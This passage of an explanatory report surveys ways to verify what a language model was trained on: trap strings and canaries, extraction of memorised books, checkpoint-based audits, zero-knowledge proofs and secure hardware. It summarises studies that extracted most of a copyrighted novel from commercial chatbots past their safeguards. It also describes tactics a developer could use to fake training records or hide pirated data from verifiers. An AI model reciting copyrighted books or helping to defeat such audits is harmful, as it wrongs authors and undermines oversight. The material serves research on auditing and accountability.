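| 10 | 0.515 | 0.506 | 0.552 |
| 100 | 0.524 | 0.521 | 0.639 |
| 1,000 | 0.557 | 0.627 | 0.748 |

Only the long, heavily repeated traps worked reasonably well. But repeating a 100-token trap 1,000 times adds 100,000 tokens, which would more than double the length of a typical book, since the books averaged 98,000. Even these traps give only modest evidence. Their score of 0.748 means that a published trap would, on average, outrank about 748 of 1,000 similar unpublished traps. An author who wants a false positive rate of one in 1,000 needs hers to outrank all of them. Traps made of stranger sentences did somewhat better, with scores of about 0.8.

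A news site could use traps more easily than a novelist, because it could spread the copies across thousands of articles and hide them from readers. Meeus and colleagues hid a trap in a web page this way and confirmed that a standard crawler picked it up.

The developer can easily undo this work by accident when removing duplicates from its data, as many developers do. Removing repeated passages might leave only one copy of the trap, and a single copy scored only 0.550 at best. Meeus and colleagues argue that most developers remove only duplicate documents, because searching for repeated passages is expensive and may make the model worse. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes "fuzzy" traps, whose copies differ slightly and should survive the removal of exact duplicates, though it says an informed and motivated developer could still find ways to remove them.

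Traps and canaries also don't help with works already in circulation. A novelist whose book has been on a pirate site since 2015 can't add one to the copies there.

### Getting a model to recite a book

The strongest evidence from a finished model is word-for-word reproduction of a long passage, which researchers call extraction. A page of a novel could plausibly continue in so many ways that a model is extremely unlikely to match the author's version by luck. Even if a model gave each correct token a probability of 90 percent, it would produce a particular 50-token continuation only about once in 200 attempts (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025, *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*). Models rarely predict unfamiliar prose nearly that well.

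Zhang and colleagues accept extraction as proof if the passage is long and unpredictable and the tester's prompt doesn't contain it. The tester also has to make sure the chatbot isn't looking the text up online, as Google's chatbot presumably did with the Hungarian news articles in the previous section.

Cooper and colleagues tested 14 models with downloadable weights on 200 books from Books3, the pirated collection that Meta and Anthropic had both downloaded. They moved through each book ten characters at a time. At each step they took 100 tokens, gave the model the first 50 and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. They counted a passage as memorised if that probability was at least one in 1,000.

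Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, even in part. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *1984* and the first Harry Potter book almost entirely. Given only the first few words of the first chapter, it produced a nearly perfect copy of the Harry Potter book.

Commercial chatbots have safeguards against reciting books, but these don't always work. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They recovered 95.8 percent of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 percent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 percent from Grok 3 and 4.0 percent from GPT-4.1. The settings differed between models, so these figures aren't a fair ranking.

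Harry Potter is also an extreme case. The researchers tried eleven books still in copyright, most of them chosen because Llama had memorised them heavily, and most attempts recovered 10 percent of the book or less. A typical novel would probably yield even less.

### Which copy, and on what terms

Extracting a long passage from a model shows that the text was in its training data, but not how the developer got it. If a model reproduced *The Lost Night*, the text could have come from any of the pirated or purchased copies in Anthropic's library. A short extract is even weaker evidence of the source, because a famous paragraph may come from a review or a fan site.

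A test might sometimes show which version of a text a model was trained on. Banaei and colleagues trained their model on the source files of some scientific papers and then tested it on the text of the finished PDFs. The trace of training was about a third as strong in the PDF text as in the source files, with an uncertainty range of 10 to 53 percent. If a pirated scan has its own typing errors, a model trained on it may therefore predict that version slightly better than the printed one. The researchers needed their twin model to measure the difference, so an author couldn't yet rely on such a test.

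Canaries are more practical for new works. A publisher could put one random string in the copy on its website and another in the file it sends to a licensed developer. If a model ranked the website's string first, the developer probably scraped the page or got it from someone who had.

Even this wouldn't show whether the developer had permission, because the text is the same whether or not it was licensed. Outside tests can therefore help to prove that a model was trained on particular data, but they can't verify a claim such as "trained only on licensed data".

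### What a clean result is worth

A developer's demonstration that its model can't recite any pirated books would be very weak evidence that it excluded them from training. Hayes and colleagues tried to extract the 713 training texts that their test had correctly identified, and found that none had a meaningful chance of being extracted. Even the easiest would have required about 230,000 attempts for a 90 percent chance of success.

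Safeguards can also hide what a model has memorised. GPT-4.1 reached the end of the first chapter of Harry Potter and then refused to continue, so the 4 percent figure may reflect its safeguards more than its training data. A developer could reduce how much text a test extracts by strengthening the model's safeguards, without removing any books from the training data.

A negative membership test on one document is also very weak evidence that the developer didn't use it. Suppose an author thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a developer used her essay. She runs a test that, like the one with the twin model, flags 3.8 percent of used documents and 1 percent of unused ones. If the test doesn't flag her essay, the chance that the developer used it falls only to 49.3 percent.

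Tests on a named collection can do better. If a tester thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a developer used the collection, and her test has an 80 percent chance of detecting it and a 5 percent false positive rate, a negative result would lower her estimate to about 17 percent. A larger sample could lower it further. In principle, an outsider could find fairly good evidence that a developer had not used Books3. She would need a close reference model and a set of similar books that the developer definitely hadn't used, which would be hard to find for books as widely copied as these.

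The claim "we used no pirated books" covers even collections that the tester has never heard of and can't test for. Tests can also miss text that has been altered. Duan and colleagues changed a tiny fraction of the tokens in texts that a model had learned from, and the tests confidently classified the altered texts as unused, often more confidently than texts the model really hadn't processed. Changing the text before training would probably have the same effect. If a developer had another model paraphrase a pirate library and trained only on the paraphrases, authors who tested the original books might find nothing.

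## Proving what a model was trained on while it is trained

Outside tests provide limited evidence because they start from the finished model. A developer can give a verifier much better evidence by keeping records during training. Training is a calculation, so anyone with the same data, code and starting point can repeat it and compare the results. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposed a protocol based on this idea. Its goal is for honest developers to pass and developers who submit a false list of data to fail, each with high probability.

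The simplest check would be to repeat the whole training run, but a government that did this for every model would need as much computing power as all the developers combined. Choi and colleagues instead have the verifier check the whole training record with tests that need little computing power, and repeat only small parts of the training. The verifier still sees the developer's data, code and model, so the developer has to trust it to keep them secret.

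### The protocol, step by step

The developer starts by computing a hash of every document, a short string that serves as the document's fingerprint. Changing a single comma produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two documents with the same one. The developer then hashes the list of hashes, together with a random number of its choice, to get a seed:

seed = H(H(document 1), H(document 2), …, H(document *n*), random number)

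The seed determines the model's initial parameters and the order in which it trains on the documents, which makes it much harder to invent a false history later. Suppose a developer has trained on pirated novels and wants a record that omits them but still leads to the same model. Without the protocol, it could claim initial parameters that were already close to the finished model's, or write artificial documents that push the parameters in the right direction. Under the protocol, any change to the documents produces a new seed, which changes the initial parameters and the order. Choi and colleagues argue that finding a false dataset that still leads to the finished model would take far too many attempts, but their argument is informal.

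A developer that publishes the seed or a similar fingerprint before training commits to its training files, because it can't swap them later without changing the fingerprint. Ten trillion tokens of text take up about 40 terabytes, which one processor core can hash in about 11 hours at roughly a gigabyte per second. A commitment would have helped in the OpenAI case, where the plaintiffs say that the recovered book datasets are incomplete, because the court could have compared the recovered files with the fingerprint.

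During training, the developer saves copies of the model's parameters, called checkpoints, at regular intervals. Large developers do this anyway in case a machine fails. The training between two checkpoints is called a segment. After training, the developer gives the verifier the training data in the order it was used, the code and settings, and all the checkpoints.

The verifier recomputes the seed and checks every segment for oddities, such as an unusually large change in the parameters. It then repeats the training for the suspicious segments and some randomly chosen ones, starting each from its saved checkpoint. The result never matches the next checkpoint exactly, because chips round numbers slightly differently from run to run. The verifier therefore accepts a segment if the difference is small compared with how far the parameters moved.

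### Testing for fresh memories

Repeating segments is expensive, so Choi and colleagues looked for a cheaper test that a verifier could run on all of them. They found that a model briefly overfits to the data it has just trained on. They measured this by taking the model's average loss on documents held out of training and subtracting its loss on the document in question:

memorisation = average loss on held-out documents − loss on this document

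On average, this score is highest at the first checkpoint after the model trains on the document, and then it falls. The verifier can therefore check whether the score for the claimed data rises in the training segment where the developer says the data was used.

For example, the verifier could take 100 documents that the developer says it used in one segment and measure how much each document's score rose. If the model trained on them at some other time, about half the scores should have risen more than the median for the whole training set. If 65 did, the probability of getting at least that many by chance is about 0.2 percent, so the developer's account of the order is probably right.

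A similar comparison gives an upper bound on how much of the claimed data the developer skipped. Skipped documents should score like held-out ones, so about 10 percent of them should fall in the bottom tenth of held-out scores. If only 4 percent of all claimed documents fall in that range, the developer skipped at most about 40 percent of the claimed documents (4 divided by 10), and probably fewer.

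Outside tests barely work on single documents. This test has an advantage over them because the verifier has copies of the model from just before and just after it trained on the data, and can pool thousands of documents. Testing 1 percent of the data adds about 1.3 percent to the compute used for training, not counting any training segments that the verifier repeats.

### The false records that the tests caught

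Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, on 8.8 billion tokens of web text. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which divided the training run into 18 segments, and then tried to defeat their own tests.

One false record joined the first half of an honest run to the second half of another run, whose early data the developer wanted to hide. The parameters changed abruptly at the join, and the later checkpoints showed no memorization of the data from before it. A more careful cheater could hide the jump by inserting a series of invented checkpoints between the two runs. The researchers chose these checkpoints so that the loss on held-out text looked normal, but the checkpoints showed no recent memorization of the data that supposedly produced them. Testing 1 percent of the data was enough to detect this.

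The researchers also tried claiming more training data than they had used. The tests consistently distinguished honest segments of training from segments in which the researchers had skipped as little as 5 percent of the data.

Adding undisclosed data matters most for claims about pirated books. The memory test can't detect it because the verifier doesn't know which documents to test, but the extra data changes the model's parameters more than the disclosed data alone would. The researchers tried adding computer code equal to 5 percent of one training segment, which was about 25 million tokens, or as much text as 190 novels. They also tried adding 50 percent more web text. In both cases the change in parameters was suspiciously large, and repeating the segment confirmed that the record was false. Novels may be harder to detect than code because they look more like the rest of the data.

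Choi and colleagues also describe false records that the protocol doesn't catch. It can miss a modest amount of data added to a few segments, and they say it "cannot yet detect copyright violations". A developer might also hide an addition by secretly lowering the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the parameters, or by combining several tricks. The memory effect is clearer in larger models, up to the largest they tested, which had 1 billion parameters, but it is weaker near the end of training.

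The protocol also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own answers. The developer can't hash those answers in advance because the model hasn't written them yet. The protocol therefore excludes the kind of fine-tuning described in the first section, where human reviewers grade several answers to the same prompt.

### How many segments to repeat

If a fraction *f* of the segments are false and the verifier repeats *n* of them at random, the chance that it picks at least one false segment is:

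1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 5 percent of the training segments are false, a verifier who repeats 60 of them, chosen at random, has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false segment. If only 1 in 1,000 is false, the chance falls to about 6 percent. In a run of 10,000 segments, 60 is 0.6 percent of the training. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of ten false segments in that run, the verifier would have to repeat about 2,600, or roughly a quarter of the run.

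Suppose each of those segments holds a billion tokens and the developer adds undisclosed novels equal to 1 percent of the tokens in ten of them. The developer would then have trained on about 770 undisclosed novels, with a 94 percent chance of escaping the random checks. The test for unusual changes in the parameters might still detect the novels, but nobody has shown that it works for additions this small.

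Even these figures assume that the verifier recognises a false segment when it repeats one. If a developer spread its pirated books thinly over the entire run, every segment would be false, but the difference in each might be too small to distinguish from rounding. Repeating segments exactly would solve this problem, because a single extra novel would change the result. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of cryptographic tools for AI, describes methods that make exact repetition possible by fixing the order of operations or recording some of the rounding decisions. The developer would then do better to put the books in very few segments and hope that the verifier picks others.

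### Proofs that reveal nothing else

Developers are unlikely to hand their data and models to every verifier that asks. In principle, a zero-knowledge proof would let them avoid this, because the verifier learns only that a statement is true. For example, a developer could publish fingerprints of a dataset and a model, then prove that a certain training program, run on that dataset, produced that model.

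To make such a proof, the developer turns the calculation into equations between polynomials and commits to all the numbers in them. The verifier then checks the equations at random points. Two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at no more than *d* points, just as two different straight lines cross at most once. If the verifier picks from *p* points, a false equation passes with probability at most *d*/*p*. These systems typically use a *p* of around 2²⁵⁵, so the risk is negligible. This lets the verifier check a huge multiplication without repeating it.

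Proving how a model was trained takes the developer far more work than training it alone. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes proofs of full training as "prohibitively expensive" for large language models. In its comparison of earlier systems, the largest network had 10.1 million parameters, and each training step took about 15 minutes to prove. At that rate, proving 18,000 steps, the number in the GPT-2 experiment, would take about six months, even though the network is one twelfth the size of that GPT-2 model.

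Researchers have extended proofs to larger models by proving only a small part of the training. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covers models of up to 13 billion parameters, but those parameters were frozen and only small added matrices (adapters) were trained. For the slowest model, proving one step on a single example took 249 seconds, and the commitments took another 554. A verifier could check the proof in under four seconds. At that rate, fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, one at a time, would take about 93 days of proving on one chip.

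*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports much faster proofs, also for adapters. Each step took 16.8 or 31.2 seconds to prove, depending on the size of the adapters, and a verifier could check the proof of the whole run in under 0.2 seconds. The model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, rose by 2 to 3 percent because the proof requires simplified arithmetic. These times are hard to compare with those of Liao and colleagues because the description of the experiments doesn't name the underlying model or give its size. The paper also counts 10,000 steps in one pass through the data, although its main dataset of 200,000 examples makes only 3,125 steps in batches of 64.

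In Liang and colleagues' method, the developer commits to a finished model, the auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves the model's loss on that text. The developer does not have to prove the training itself. Liang and colleagues estimate that the proof would take 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters and 512 tokens of text. They added up separate measurements of the main operations to get this figure and did not time a complete proof.

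This method doesn't directly show what the developer trained on, but it could help with the outside tests in the previous section. An author who hid a canary on her web page needs the model's loss on 1,000 random strings, which many commercial services don't reveal. The developer could prove those losses without giving her the model. This would take about a day and a half if each string needed its own proof.

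### Secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. In a process called attestation, the chip signs a statement of which software it loaded, using a key that traces back to the manufacturer. If the training program records the hash of each document it reads, the signed statement lets a verifier trust that record without seeing the documents.

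Confidential computing slows training much less than a zero-knowledge proof does. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, trained two models, with 41 billion and about 43 billion parameters, on eight linked chips with and without the protection. It made training 11 to 13 percent slower in a standard number format and 24 percent slower in a more compact one. Nearly all of the delay came from encrypting the traffic between chips.

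But all eight chips were in one machine, and leading developers train on thousands of machines. With protection on, chips in different machines have to exchange data through the main processors, which would probably increase the delay. Asad and Grunseid, who work for a company called Confidential.ai, didn't measure this. They also didn't test whether the protection withstands an attack or how long attestation takes.

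The table compares the largest models and the costs.

| Method | Largest model | Reported cost | What the verifier relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints and repeated segments (Choi and colleagues) | 124 million parameters for the false records | 1.3% of training, plus repeated segments | Statistical tests and its own repeats |
| Zero-knowledge proof of full training (earlier work cited by Liang and colleagues) | 10.1 million | About 15 minutes per step | Cryptography |
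| Zero-knowledge proof for adapters (Liao and colleagues) | 13 billion | Up to 13 minutes per step on one example | Cryptography |
| Zero-knowledge proof for adapters (Akgül and colleagues) | Not named in the description of the experiments | 17 to 31 seconds per step | Cryptography |
| Secure hardware (Asad and Grunseid) | About 43 billion | 11 to 24% more time | The chip makers |

Relying on the chip makers is a weakness here because the developer has the machines in its own building and a motive to tamper with them. Allen and colleagues describe side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from signs such as timing, as a recurring problem. The verifier also has to read the training program. If the program can load an extra file without recording it, the chip's attestation that the program ran will be true but won't reveal the file.

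### The same bytes from a different source

Even a perfect proof of training would show only which bytes the developer used, not where it got them. Anthropic had three pirated copies of *The Lost Night* and a scan of a copy it had bought. If a developer stripped the formatting from such files and corrected the scanning errors, the texts could be identical and have the same hash, and the proof would then be the same whichever copy the developer used.

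Akgül and colleagues try to include provenance by adding each document's source and licence to its fingerprint. The developer can then prove that it used only documents with permitted labels, or that no more than a certain share came from a sensitive field such as medicine. They write that violations are "cryptographically impossible to hide", but this is true only of violations that show up in the labels. Researchers who audited popular fine-tuning datasets found that more than half of the licences were miscategorised. A developer who trained on those datasets could prove that every document had a permitted label even if some of the actual licences didn't permit the use.

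Synthetic data creates a similar gap. The European form is meant to stop developers from training a public model on stories by a private model that learned from pirated novels. A developer that did this could still give a valid proof for the public model, because the novels were never in that model's training data. A proof of fine-tuning has the same problem if the developer started from somebody else's model. The proofs by Liao and colleagues cover the adapters but not the trillions of tokens that other companies used to train the base models.

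### What a proof of training needs alongside it

To connect the training data with its source, a verifier needs records signed by someone other than the developer. A publisher could sign a statement giving a file's hash, the buyer's name and the permitted uses. *ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) proposes a similar approach for fields such as healthcare. The method uses signed metadata to tie a model to authorised datasets, without proving every training step.

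The developer usually cleans the text before training, which changes the text's hash, so the developer would also have to prove how the signed file became the training text. Akgül and colleagues include a fingerprint of the cleaning code for this purpose. Secure hardware could run the cleaning as well as the training.

Most websites don't sign their pages, but Allen and colleagues describe tools called oracles that can prove data came from a particular site without changes to its servers. An oracle can't establish that the data is correct or that the site had the right to publish it. For example, a developer could use one to prove that it had downloaded a novel from LibGen, a pirate library. Signatures have the same limit, so a verifier would still have to compare the signed records with contracts and ask publishers what they had sold.

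A proof also needs fixed definitions. To prove "we used no pirated books", a developer has to turn it into a claim a computer can check, such as that no document came from a source on a certain list. Whoever writes the list then decides what counts as pirated. Similarly, if a developer defines "customer" as a business with a contract, it can prove that it used no customer data even if it trained on chats from free accounts. With a zero-knowledge proof, the verifier can't look at the data and notice this, so the definitions have to be public and settled before training begins.

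Finally, the verifier needs an account of all the computing the developer used, or it can't rule out an unreported model that supplied synthetic data. This account would have to be extremely precise. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so training a model with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes about 5 × 10²² operations. Suppose a developer performs 10²⁷ operations in a year and accounts for 99.9 percent of them. The missing 0.1 percent would be enough to train about 20 such models. The developer could also buy synthetic data from a vendor, as Adobe does for some of its synthetic data, and the vendor would then need to account for its own computing.

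The verifier would also have to confirm that the model the company sells is the one whose training it proved. Liang and colleagues cite zero-knowledge systems that can show whether a particular answer came from a committed model, but these require extra computation for every answer checked.

### What developers can do now

No published zero-knowledge method can prove what a leading model was trained on as it is trained. Allen and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that the ability to verify training lags far behind what state-of-the-art models would require. The law doesn't encourage developers to produce such proofs, since neither the European form nor California's list of twelve topics requires even a fingerprint of the data.

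Some open developers already publish enough for outsiders to check what data their models were trained on. The research group EleutherAI released the Pythia models with their checkpoints and the exact order of their training data, which let Choi and colleagues test their method on them. The Allen Institute for AI published enough about OLMo 2 for Banaei and colleagues to rerun part of its training. Anyone with enough computing power could repeat a segment of either model's training and compare the result. But a matching result would not show that the data was obtained legally. Pythia's dataset, the Pile, included Books3, a collection of pirated books.
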